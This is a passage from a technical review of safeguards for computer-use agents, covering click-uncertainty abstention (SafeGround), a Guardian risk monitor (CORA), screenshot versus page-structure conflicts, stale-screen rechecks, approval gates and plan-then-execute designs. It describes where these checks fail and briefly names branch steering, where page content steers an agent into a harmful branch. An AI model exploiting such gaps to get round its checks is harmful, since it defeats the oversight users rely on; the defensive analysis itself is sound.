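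## SafeGround: declining to click when the agent is uncertain

A guardrail that judges buttons by their appearance treats easy and doubtful clicks alike. An agent would interrupt its user less often if it stopped only when it was unsure where to click, which researchers call abstention. Abstention requires a measure of the agent's uncertainty and a limit on how much is acceptable. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, February 2026) provides both. It has the model choose where to click ten times for the same step, measures how widely the answers scatter, and sets a limit meant to carry a statistical guarantee.

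### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

The command click(450,320) doesn't show how likely the model was to choose another point. The model writes a coordinate one digit at a time and gives every possible digit a probability, but the harness receives only the chosen digits. A command to click "Save draft" therefore looks the same whether "Send to customer" was almost as likely or had almost no chance of being chosen.

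The simplest remedy is to ask the model how sure it is. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, tried this with three open models on ScreenSpot-Pro. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct click gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. The models' ratings of their own confidence from 1 to 10 scored between 0.40 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Asking whether the click was correct worked better for two of the models, but the third, EvoCUA-8B, gave correct and wrong clicks the same 98% probability of being right.

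Models also tend to be overconfident. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, found that on ScreenSpot-Pro, several models' stated confidence and the probabilities they assigned to their coordinate digits both exceeded their accuracy. They then trained a model to state its confidence with each click, rewarding high confidence near the centre of the target and zero confidence outside it. This brought confidence closer to accuracy, but only developers who can retrain the model can use this method.

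Some commercial models do much better. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.966 on a set of ordinary phone, web and desktop screens. The model was right on 95% of the 125 clicks where it stated high confidence and 2% of the 148 where it stated low confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.524 with the same method and screens. A developer therefore can't rely on stated confidence without first testing it on the model and software they plan to use.

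### Ten clicks instead of one

SafeGround needs only the model's answers, so it works with commercial models that hide their internal probabilities. The model receives the same screenshot and instruction ten times, with enough randomness in its sampling for the answers to vary. SafeGround then does the following:

1. It divides the screen into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and calculates the share of the ten clicks in each.
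2. It keeps only squares whose share is more than 30% of the busiest square's.
3. It joins neighbouring squares into regions and gives each region a score *S*, the average share of its squares.

If there are *M* regions, ranked from the highest score *S*₁ downwards, SafeGround also converts the scores into proportions *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. It then calculates three measures of uncertainty (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

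- Gap: *U*(gap) = 1 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *S*₁
- Entropy: *U*(entropy) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *M*
- Concentration: *U*(conc) = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

The gap measure is high when the top two regions are nearly tied. Entropy is high when the clicks are spread evenly over all the regions, and the concentration measure is high when no region dominates. If there is only one region, the gap measure becomes 1 − *S*₁, with a minimum of 0.1, and the other two can be taken as zero. The final score is 0.2 × *U*(gap) + 0.2 × *U*(entropy) + 0.6 × *U*(conc).

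Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has to press "Save draft". Six of the ten clicks land in one square on "Save draft" and four in one square on "Send to customer". The region scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The gap measure is 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 0.67, the entropy measure is 0.97, and the concentration measure is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. The final score is 0.62. Other splits give these results:

| Clicks on "Save draft" and "Send to customer" | Gap | Entropy | Concentration | Final score |
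|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The score jumps between the third and fourth rows because the 30% rule discards a button that receives only one or two of the ten clicks. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues picked the click to carry out at random from the ten, so with a split of eight and two, the agent would have a one in five chance of pressing "Send to customer" even though SafeGround would report almost no uncertainty. A developer could avoid this risk by always clicking in the largest region.

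Scattered clicks don't always mean the agent is uncertain about the target, either. SafeGround maps clicks to squares of pixels rather than buttons, so ten correct clicks spread along a wide button can form several separate regions and produce a high uncertainty score.

Repeated sampling also takes about ten times as much computation per click. SafeGround's combined score had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.80 when Li and colleagues retested it on their three models. Their own method, which needs only one run, scored 0.79 to 0.90. It measures how uncertain the model was about each digit of the coordinate and gives the hundreds digit 100 times the weight of the units digit, since a wrong hundreds digit moves the click by at least 100 units on the coordinate grid. But it requires the digit probabilities. Kumar and colleagues report that these were not available for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models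 they tested.

### Setting the limit

A score of 0.62 is of little use without a limit above which the agent declines to click. SafeGround sets this limit using a calibration set of screenshots and instructions whose correct targets are known. For each candidate limit, it counts the clicks it would accept (*n*) and how many of them are wrong (*X*).

The observed error rate, *X*/*n*, may be lower than the true rate by chance. SafeGround therefore calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of *X* or fewer errors. If 10 of 200 accepted clicks are wrong, the observed rate is 5% but the bound is about 8%. The user chooses a permitted error level, and SafeGround uses the loosest limit whose bound does not exceed that level. This is intended to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted clicks will stay below the permitted level.

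The calculation is simplest when the calibration set contains no accepted errors. If the true error rate is *R*, the chance of *n* correct clicks in a row is (1 − *R*)^*n*. To certify a permitted level *α* with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *R* equals *α*, which gives

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *α*)

A permitted error level of 1% requires 299 accepted clicks without a mistake, and a level of 0.1% requires 2,995. If there is one mistake, the 1% level requires 473 accepted clicks.

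These figures count only accepted clicks, so if the limit rejects half of all clicks, the developer needs about twice as many labelled examples. A company that sends 20 invoices a day would take three weeks to collect 299 examples of pressing the right Send button, and about seven months to collect 2,995. It could collect them faster in a test copy of the software. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 examples, so even a model that got all of them right could not be certified to have an error rate below about 0.19%.

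### The problem of trying many limits

The guarantee has a gap because Wang and colleagues prove it for a single limit fixed in advance, but their algorithm tries a limit at every uncertainty score in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes. The algorithm doesn't correct for trying multiple limits, of which there could be more than 300 in their main test.

A limit that is too loose has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and one lucky pass may be enough for the algorithm to choose it. With 20 unrelated limits, each just too loose, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be 64%. Neighbouring limits accept nearly the same clicks, so the real chance is much lower than 64%, but it can be higher than 5%.

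In the experiments, the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed below the permitted level. This is reassuring about typical performance, but the guarantee concerns how often an individual calibration exceeds the level, which cannot be determined from an average.

One standard correction is to choose the candidate limits in advance and divide the 5% among them. With 20 limits, this raises the number of error-free clicks needed for a 1% level from 299 to 597. Another correction is to test the limits in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, but the strictest limit must accept at least 299 clicks, or it will fail for lack of evidence.

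### Results at a permitted error level of 34%

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround with six open grounding models on ScreenSpot-Pro. They used a fifth of the examples for calibration and passed every click above the limit to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. The best result came from Holo1.5-7B at a permitted error level of 0.34:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B alone | 52.41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 53.28% |
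| Holo1.5-7B, with uncertain clicks passed to Gemini | 58.66% |

The combination beat Gemini alone by 5.38 points, which shows that the uncertainty score is informative. The two models fail on partly different screens, and the score helps decide which one should click.

The result is much weaker as protection against harmful clicks. With a permitted error level of 0.34, up to 34 of every 100 accepted final clicks on payments or deletions could land in the wrong place without breaching the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover the clicks that Gemini makes, and the combined system got 41% of all clicks wrong. An uncertain click on a payment should go to a person.

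SafeGround cannot always meet a stricter level, because some wrong clicks have uncertainty scores as low as those of correct clicks, and no limit can separate them. With the model GTA1-7B, none of the tested levels below 0.46 was attainable. SafeGround reports this during calibration, so a developer learns that the desired level is out of reach before the agent makes a payment.

GPT-6 Astra misses only 7.3% of targets on this benchmark, but to reduce errors to 1% of accepted clicks, an uncertainty score would still have to catch about 87% of those misses, and more if it also rejected correct clicks. When Li and colleagues let EvoCUA-8B decline half of its clicks, their method caught 79% of the wrong ones. The leading models' remaining mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than EvoCUA's, and none of these papers tests a model as accurate as Astra.

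### CORA: limiting harmful actions on phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), published in April, sets its limit on harmful actions instead of missed targets, because a click can miss harmlessly or hit its target and do damage. Before a phone agent taps, types or swipes, a model called the Guardian scores the action's risk from 0 to 1, based on the user's original goal, the current screen, the recent history and the action itself. CORA carries out actions that score below a threshold and passes the rest to a second model, the Diagnostician, which recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or aborting.

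CORA chooses its threshold from *n* labelled steps. If a threshold would let *H* harmful actions through, it is acceptable when

(*H* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. CORA takes the highest acceptable threshold. It doesn't have to correct for trying many thresholds, because raising the threshold never reduces the number of harmful actions let through.

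When no harmful actions get through, CORA needs 99 calibration steps for a permitted level of 1%, while SafeGround needs 299 clicks. CORA needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. Its bound holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so a particular set may produce a threshold that is too loose. SafeGround is designed to stay within the limit for at least 95% of calibration sets.

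SafeGround and CORA also calculate their error rates differently. SafeGround limits the share of errors among the clicks it accepts. Feng and colleagues describe CORA's limit in similar terms, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those CORA stops. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and CORA carries out 100 of them, ten of which are harmful, the result meets a 1% limit even though one in ten of the actions carried out did harm.

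On 1,075 test steps with a 5% limit, the Guardian let through 90% of actions, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and carried out. In a test that added the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the harmful share was 5.67%, above the limit, probably because the Diagnostician released actions the Guardian had stopped. The guarantee does not cover those releases. If both tests used the same steps, the published percentages imply that 36 more actions went ahead and 35 of them were harmful.

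The researchers also created Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful tasks and 150 benign ones. On the harmful tasks, CORA carried out harmful actions on 4.37% of steps, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, the underlying agent, on its own. CORA's advantage is that it acted on 79.8% of steps, compared with AutoGLM's 44.4%. The paper calls this figure the "Goal Achievement Rate", but its definition counts actions carried out, not goals achieved. By that definition, harmful actions fell from about 8% to 5.5% of actions carried out, though the paper's table gives a smaller fall, from 6.4% to 5.3%.

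CORA's false stops varied greatly between tests. It intervened on only 0.42% of steps in the benign Phone-Harm tasks, but on MobileRisk, a separate benchmark, it flagged 54% of the safe cases while catching 76% of the unsafe ones.

Whether the Guardian would catch a misread button depends on how independent it is of the agent. It receives a tap as coordinates, so it must identify the button itself. Feng and colleagues built it from a version of AutoGLM, the same model family as the agent it supervised, and shrank the screenshots to at most 512 pixels on each side. A small label that the agent misreads at full size will be even harder to read in the smaller image. The Guardian can also use the phone's list of screen elements when available, which would make it more independent.

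### When the guarantee does not apply

Both guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the agent's later actions come from the same mixture of screens and tasks. A limit calibrated on ScreenSpot-Pro therefore carries no guarantee for the bookkeeper's invoicing program. If the company calibrates on the program itself, it has to recalibrate when the supplier redesigns the page or the company changes the agent's model. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to calibration examples from the apps people use most, but they do not claim that this fully restores the guarantee.

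Small mismatches can matter even within a benchmark. Kumar and colleagues used a related method to draw circles around Gemini 3.1 Pro's clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. The circles were calibrated to contain the centre of the target 95% of the time, but did so 92.6% of the time. Clicks from the same task also tend to resemble each other, so 299 clicks from ten long sessions are weaker evidence than 299 from separate tasks.

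Another weakness is that the guarantee limits only the average error rate across all accepted clicks. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 accepted clicks, of which 9,900 are routine and 100 are payments. If it gets 0.5% of the routine clicks and 20% of the payment clicks wrong, its overall error rate is about 0.7%, which still meets a 1% limit. The company could calibrate payment clicks separately, but it would need at least 299 accepted examples of payment clicks to do so.

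The hardest errors to catch are the ones the model makes every time. If all ten clicks wrongly land on "Send to customer", SafeGround gives the lowest possible uncertainty score, 0.02, and the agent sends the invoice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is less informative for models whose answers hardly vary. Kumar and colleagues tested a large open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on ScreenSpot-Pro and found that agreement among five samples was no better than chance at telling right clicks from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.505. Measures based on digit probabilities have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that only 40.5% of clicks were correct among the 5% in which one version of UI-TARS was most confident.

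SafeGround counts consistent errors that appear in the calibration set, so they make strict levels unattainable but do not break the guarantee. An outdated or altered screenshot is more dangerous, because calibration sets of ordinary screenshots contain no such cases. All ten samples are based on the same misleading screenshot, so they can agree perfectly and the agent can still click the wrong button.

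Kumar and colleagues advise against automatically approving clicks with low uncertainty scores in irreversible financial, medical or destructive work. A developer can still use a high score to stop the agent before a payment, as long as a low score does not switch off the other checks.

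## Conflicting and outdated screens: comparing sources and looking again

An agent needs evidence beyond a single screenshot to catch the errors that SafeGround's repeated sampling misses. It can compare the screenshot with the page structure or look at the screen again just before it clicks.

### What pixels and page structure leave out

An agent working from a screenshot has to read each label and estimate each button's position. The page structure lists the same elements as text, usually with their names, types and positions. For the bookkeeper's invoice, it might include a button named "Save draft" centred at (450,320).

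Page structure has its own faults. If a programmer never named an icon, it may be listed only as "button". The list can also include invisible elements. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a human review of an older collection of Android screens, in which 10.6% of entries had no valid counterpart on the screen and 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry. Other entries are out of date because the page changed after the harness copied the list.

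Some programs provide almost no structured information about what is on screen. A web page can draw its controls on a canvas, an area that a script fills with pixels, and the list of screen elements may then include the canvas but nothing inside it. A remote-desktop window displays pictures sent from another computer, so the local list usually contains the window but none of its buttons.

*Tactile* (2026) fills such gaps by adding text that software reads from the pixels, and it labels each element with its source. The label matters because text read from the screenshot can't serve as an independent check on the screenshot. For saved work, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) uses a third source. It has the agent inspect the saved file, since the screen only shows the program's rendering of it. If the agent typed 1,300 instead of 7,300, the file will contain the wrong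 figure, and comparing it with the original invoice can reveal the error.

### Which source agents believe

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the screenshot and the page structure disagree. They assembled 735 items from web, mobile and desktop screens, each with a question about something visible. In one, the screenshot shows a control labelled "Reservations", but the researchers changed its name in the page structure to "Budget Truck". They asked each model what the control said, first with the screenshot alone and then with both sources. The correct answer was always the one on the screen.

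The structure-following rate is the share of conflicts in which the model gives the structure's wrong answer. That alone could reflect poor eyesight, so the researchers also calculated a "perception-fusion gap", which counts only the items the model had answered correctly from the screenshot. These are the results for 120 items of web text:

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Structure-following rate | Perception-fusion gap |
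|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 therefore got wrong about half of the items it had answered correctly from the picture alone. Two people given both sources for a mixed set of 120 items chose the structure's answer about 3% of the time. The models did better with icons and switches, where most general-purpose models kept to the picture. The study does not cover the stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.4. But a developer who adds page structure to make up for weak perception should test how the agent handles such conflicts, because the structure could cause errors that a screenshot-only agent would not make.

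The edits were artificial, so the researchers also collected 225 real disagreements from 38 live websites. Many were harmless, such as a hidden description worded differently from the visible label, and the four open models followed the structure in at most 8% of those. But when the structure held an old value for a price ticker, clock or counter, the models reported that value instead of the one on the screen in 38% to 88% of cases. That range comes from only 42 items on 11 sites.

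In those cases the harness had copied the structure before taking the screenshot. If it had taken the screenshot first, the structure would have been right. Recording when the harness captured each source, and capturing both again if they disagree, is therefore more useful than a general rule to trust one of them.

### Stopping the wrong action and completing the right one

A false belief matters more once the agent acts on it. Zhang and colleagues also asked agents to click an element with a given label, after swapping that label in the structure with another element's, as if the bookkeeper's page listed the Send button as "Save draft". Three open models that chose an element by its number in the list clicked the wrongly named one in 80% to 100% of cases. Two agents that gave screen coordinates did so in 2% to 7%.

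Switching every agent to coordinates would be a poor remedy. When the researchers varied only how Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave its answers on Android, coordinates reduced structure-following from 90% to 11%. But even without a conflict, the model missed the right element 43% of the time with coordinates, compared with 4% with list numbers.

The researchers then compared three remedies against an unprotected agent. The first was an instruction to trust the pixels. The second was a certificate check, which crops the picture around the chosen element and blocks the action if the crop does not show the goal. The third, their own consistency gate, makes the same check, but after a failure it searches the other elements for one whose picture matches the goal.

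They reported three measures. A hijack is a click on the element that the structure wrongly names. A blocked action is a refusal. The error rate covers every case in which the agent fails to click the right element, including refusals. The ranges below are for four open models on web tasks with swapped text:

| Protection | Hijacked | Blocked | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 0% | 96–100% |
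| Instruction to trust the pixels | 92–97% | 0% | 95–100% |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 59–77% | 96–100% |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 0% | 56–75% |

The instruction barely helped, although a similar one had made GPT-5.4 correct 82% of its wrong answers about web text. One difference is that these agents had to pick an entry from the list. An agent looking for "Save draft" finds that name on the wrong entry, regardless of its instructions about pixels.

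The certificate check prevented most of the hijacks, but the agent completed almost no additional tasks. With the check, 100 conflicts produced 22 hijacks, 77 refusals and one other failure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The error rate was 100% with and without the check, because a refusal doesn't save the draft. Still, an unsaved draft is much better for the bookkeeper than an invoice sent to a customer by mistake.

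The check did even better with stale elements, cutting hijacks from 69–95% to zero. The error rate again stayed close to its old level, at 79–99%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that only the consistency gate reduced both hijacks and errors. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gate found the right element in 44 of 100 conflicts. But it never refused, so the other 56 were presumably wrong clicks, half of them on elements that neither source had suggested. Subtracting refusals from errors gives wrong actions in 23% to 40% of conflicts with the certificate check, and 56% to 75% with the gate. The gate is better for work the user can easily undo. The certificate check is safer before a payment or an email, with a person taking over when it refuses.

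The certificate check also causes false stops. When the sources agreed, it raised the error rate to 6–10% on web tasks and as high as 48% on Android. Without protection, three of the models had error rates of at most 5%.

### The seconds between looking and clicking

Comparing the screenshot with the page structure does not help if the page changes after the harness captures both. The two will agree, but both will be out of date.

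Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between the screenshot and the click on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The model spends most of that time deciding what to do, so a faster model would shorten it.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which timing can defeat an agent:

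- **Missed:** a warning appears and disappears between screenshots.
- **Stale:** a newer screenshot is available before the agent commits to its click, but it uses the old one.
- **Invalidated:** the click is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when the program receives it.
- **Late:** the click arrives after the chance to act has passed.

In one of their tests, which closely resembles the bookkeeper's problem, a banner loaded after two seconds and moved the button while the model was still working. Clicks at the original coordinates missed the button in all 100 trials. When software updated the coordinates from a newer screenshot, without running the model again, all 100 clicks landed. The updating code was specific to each task, so a developer could not simply add it to a general agent.

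Running the model again can make a click more likely to miss. With a balloon drifting at two pixels per second, the original click hit every time, but an agent that started over when it detected the movement missed every time, because the balloon kept moving during the extra delay. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, starting over worked in 99 of 100 trials. Most office pages also stay still after a change, so running the model again is usually worth the delay.

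*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a screen change made the action outdated in 17.4% of a standard agent's steps on 100 OSWorld tasks. The figure is inferred from screen changes, so it may include steps where the change would have done no harm.

Some changes to a web page can't be handled by correcting where the agent clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages where the layout moved, a value changed or a code expired. Every agent failed on at least one type of change. Three agents that selected elements by reference instead of by coordinates handled all the layout changes, but still failed when the content changed. In one test, the user sets a limit of $600 for a plane ticket, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding. Pressing the Buy button is then wrong, even though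 the button hasn't moved.

### Looking again before the click

Xu's remedy is to compare the screen the model used with the screen at the last moment. The harness keeps the original screenshot and a list of open windows, then does the following before each click:

1. It takes a new screenshot.
2. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target in the two pictures, using a similarity score that equals 1 when they are identical. It cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
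3. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels have noticeably changed.
4. It checks for new windows with words such as "warning" or "security" in the title, and cancels if it finds one.
5. If nothing has triggered a cancellation, it sends the click.

All this takes less than a tenth of a second. If the banner moves "Send to customer" to (450,320), the square around the target changes and the harness cancels the click. In Xu's tests, the method caught all 180 deliberate changes that left a visible trace, but almost none of those that didn't, because the two pictures it compares are then identical.

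The check caused no false stops in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 10%. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the 0.2% limit equals an area of about 64 by 64 pixels. A small advertisement can exceed that. A total that changes from 1,300 to 7,300 alters far fewer pixels, so the check could stop the agent for the advertisement and miss the new total.

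Su and colleagues tried a version of the check on 49 tasks with constantly changing web pages. The success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3%, mainly because harmless updates triggered the check. Their own system, NightWatch, raised the success rate to 44.2%, using a small model that monitors the screen continuously and answers questions such as whether a dialog has appeared or the target is still there. These differences are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Removing the step that cancels outdated actions had a clearer effect, raising the share of actions whose target had changed before the click from 3.6% to 15.9%.

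On OSWorld, the single check reduced outdated actions from 17.4% to 12.2% of steps, and NightWatch reduced them to 8.3%. NightWatch cancelled only about three actions per 100 tasks there, so most of the improvement probably came from waiting for the screen to settle before taking the screenshot.

For web pages, Jiang and colleagues use the browser's own monitoring tools, which report changes to the text, elements and layout. If anything relevant has changed since the agent looked, their software cancels the action and alerts the user. One agent that had failed all 14 of their test cases passed all 14 after they added this software. Warning the agent about page changes in its instructions made no difference.

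All these checks detect only changes to the screen, so they miss a misreading when the page stays still. If the agent mistakes "Send to customer" for "Save draft", the screenshots before and after will match and the click will go ahead. The harness also needs to check what the button is, either by comparing its name with the agent's intention or by classifying the click target, as Liu and colleagues did.

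### The last tenth of a second

Even a check just before the click leaves a gap. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between their check and the action. When they deliberately timed page changes to fall within that gap, they succeeded two or three times in 1,000 trials. An accidental change is even less likely to fall there, but an agent that makes thousands of payments would eventually encounter one.

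Closing the gap requires an atomic command, which combines the check and the action so that nothing can happen between them. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent send the browser an action together with a condition. For the bookkeeper, the command might be "press the button named 'Save draft' on invoice 1042, if it is still there and the total is still 7,300". The browser would either press the button or report that the condition was no longer true. Browsers do not yet offer such a command to outside agents.

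Naming the element also protects against some errors unrelated to timing. If the agent correctly decides to save but would have given the coordinates of "Send to customer", the name still leads to the right button. This depends on the page structure being correct, as the experiment with swapped labels showed, so a careful harness would also check the picture at the named element's position.

The system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) already does some of this. It looks up a named element again immediately before acting, and refuses to act if the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, rather than substituting one with a similar name. For clicks by coordinates, it checks whether the arrangement of windows has changed since the agent looked. That would catch a new window over the invoice, but not a banner inside the page, because a banner doesn't change the arrangement of windows.

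### Why waiting for approval makes it worse

A confirmation gate adds the user's response time to the delay between the screenshot and the click. If the agent takes 6.5 seconds to choose a click and the user takes a minute to approve it, the screenshot is more than ten times as old when the click lands as it would be without the gate. If the agent asks by text message and the user replies after lunch, the screenshot may be an hour old.

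Suppose a relevant part of the page changes at random about once every five minutes. The chance of a change during a gap of *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/300):

| Gap | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|
| 0.13 seconds (after a last-moment check) | 0.04% |
| 6.5 seconds (agent alone) | 2% |
| 66.5 seconds (agent and a one-minute approval) | 20% |

The rate is invented, and many business pages change less often. But the comparison shows why the harness has to look again after the user approves, even if it looked before asking.

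A safeguard against outdated screens also has to check the live page. *Nexus* (2026) describes one that gives each recorded observation a revision number and rejects actions based on an old revision. When the page changed but the system took no new snapshot, the last recorded revision still counted as current, and the outdated action went through in both trials.

An approval should apply to one specific state of the application. When a bookkeeper approves sending an invoice, the harness can store the invoice number, recipient, total and target button with the approval, then read them again from the application just before the click. If only the button's position has changed, the harness can find the new position and proceed. If the recipient or total has changed, the approval expires and the agent has to ask again, showing the new values.

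If the harness stored the whole screen and cancelled an approval whenever a pixel changed, every clock update or notification would trigger another request and add to approval fatigue. If it stored only the button, the agent could send 7,300 after the user approved a payment of 1,300. Approvals also need a time limit, because some changes never appear on the page. For example, a supplier might email the company to say that the supplier's bank account has closed, while the payment form still shows the old details.

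## Single-shot planning: fixing the click sequence in advance

If users approve every action separately, the agent keeps interrupting them, and the screenshot gets older during each wait. Approving the whole sequence of clicks before the agent starts avoids both problems, but the preview has to describe each click well enough for the user to judge it, and the agent then has to carry out the clicks as described.

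### What a preview can contain

A preview can describe a click by its coordinates, by the name of the element, or by the result it should have.

| Content | In the invoice example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | click(450,320) | The user cannot tell which button is there. |
| Named element | Click "Save draft" | The agent may attach the name to the wrong target. |
| Intended result | Invoice 1042 is saved and unsent | Nobody can check the result until after the click. |

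A name is the easiest of these to approve, but even if a user correctly approves "click Submit", the agent can still press something else. Playwright, a Microsoft tool for controlling browsers, gives an agent the page structure with a short reference for each element. In Playwright's *Interaction* documentation, an example "Submit" button has the reference e12, and the agent clicks it by returning e12. The tool definition reproduced in Glama's *browser_click* has a separate field for a description of the element, and the software uses that description to get permission.

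Suppose an expenses page lists "Submit" as e12 and "Withdraw claim" as e15. The agent writes "Submit button" in the description but gives e15 as the target. The bookkeeper wants to submit the claim and reasonably approves the click, but the browser withdraws the claim.

Software can prevent this mismatch by taking the description from the target instead of from the agent, but only on a page that is already open. If a task spans several pages, the later ones have not loaded when the user reads the preview, so their buttons have no coordinates or references yet. A preview of the whole task can therefore contain only names and intended results, which a model must later turn into clicks. Anthropic's browser agent offers an even more general plan for approval, listing the websites it will use and the approach it will follow. The agent then works independently within those limits.

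### A plan written without seeing the screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose plan is a complete program. They kept the model that writes the plan from seeing any page, so that malicious text on a page could not give the agent new instructions.

The planner is a model that receives the user's request and a list of functions it can use. It writes the whole program in one go, with branches for what the screen might show. Ordinary software then runs the program. Whenever the program needs information about the screen, the software sends a question to a separate perception model, which returns a description, a yes-or-no answer or a set of coordinates. The planner never sees these answers, and the perception model cannot change the program.

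Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to send invoice 1042 if the manager has approved it, and otherwise to save it as a draft. The plan might be:

1. Get a description of the invoice's approval status from the perception model.
2. Compare the description with the statement "the manager has approved invoice 1042".
3. If they agree, get the coordinates of "Send to customer" and click there.
4. If they disagree, get the coordinates of "Save draft" and click there.

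Real plans are much longer because the planner has no information about whether the browser is open, which page is showing or whether a cookie banner covers it. Foerster and colleagues instruct the planner to observe the screen and verify its assumptions before each action, and to include alternatives in case of failure. These instructions and a function for verifying assumptions raised the number of tasks completed within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60.

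### What the plan guarantees

The system guarantees that the agent carries out only instructions the planner wrote, in an order the plan allows. If the plan contains no step that types a password, misreading the screen cannot add one. An ordinary agent that lands on an unexpected page may improvise more actions there, while this one can only continue with the plan or stop.

The guarantee does not cover whether the agent takes the right path. If the perception model reads "Not approved" as "Approved", the software follows the branch for approved invoices and sends an unapproved one to the customer, even though the planner made no mistake and every step was in the plan. Someone who controls part of a page can also cause such errors deliberately, an attack the researchers call branch steering.

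The guarantee also does not ensure that a click hits its target. The perception model may correctly report that the manager has not approved the invoice, so the software takes the branch for saving a draft. When asked where to click, the model may still return the coordinates of "Send to customer". Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that, in general, fixing a program in advance does not determine what its planned clicks will do.

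Such errors can occur at many points in a plan. The average plan in Foerster and colleagues' study had about 40 branches, 24 of which depended on a model's answer about the screen. If a run relied on 12 such answers and each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there would be an 11% chance of at least one wrong answer. Some wrong answers would be harmless, because the plan often has another way to reach the same result.

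The verification step compares the planner's written prediction with a text description of the screen. If the perception model wrote that description and got it wrong, the comparison repeats the error. The planner can instead take the description from the page structure, which makes verification a better check on a misread screenshot. The system also checks whether the screen changed after each click, but the screen also changes when the agent presses the wrong button.

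### Extra checks on the perception model

Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of checking the perception model's answers. In the simpler version, another model compared the answer with the page structure. The fuller version also had a model from a different company compare the answer with the screenshot.

| | Page structure | Page structure and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately altered pages detected | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
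| Ordinary tasks wrongly stopped | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

The two sets of altered pages differed, so the top row does not show that the simpler check is better. The false stops accumulated over up to five attempts per task, and nearly all involved genuine cookie banners. The researchers had told the checking models to look for fake banners in advertisements, so these results are weak evidence about whether the models would notice an ordinary misread button. Planning in advance used 1.9 times as much text processing as an unrestricted agent, and adding the fuller check raised that to 6.6 times.

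*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the web request a click produces. Before the agent starts, the system attaches limits to each branch of the plan. For example, the branch for saving a draft might allow only a request that saves invoice 1042. If the click lands on "Send to customer", the browser attempts a different request, and the system blocks it. The check doesn't need a model to read the screen, so it is a strong protection against wrong coordinates.

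The check requires an approved description of the site's operations. Without one, the software can check only which site receives the request, so it usually can't distinguish saving an invoice from sending it, because both requests go to the same site. The limits can also be wrong, since a language model writes them. In a test of 30 cases, the limits were too loose in one and too strict in another.

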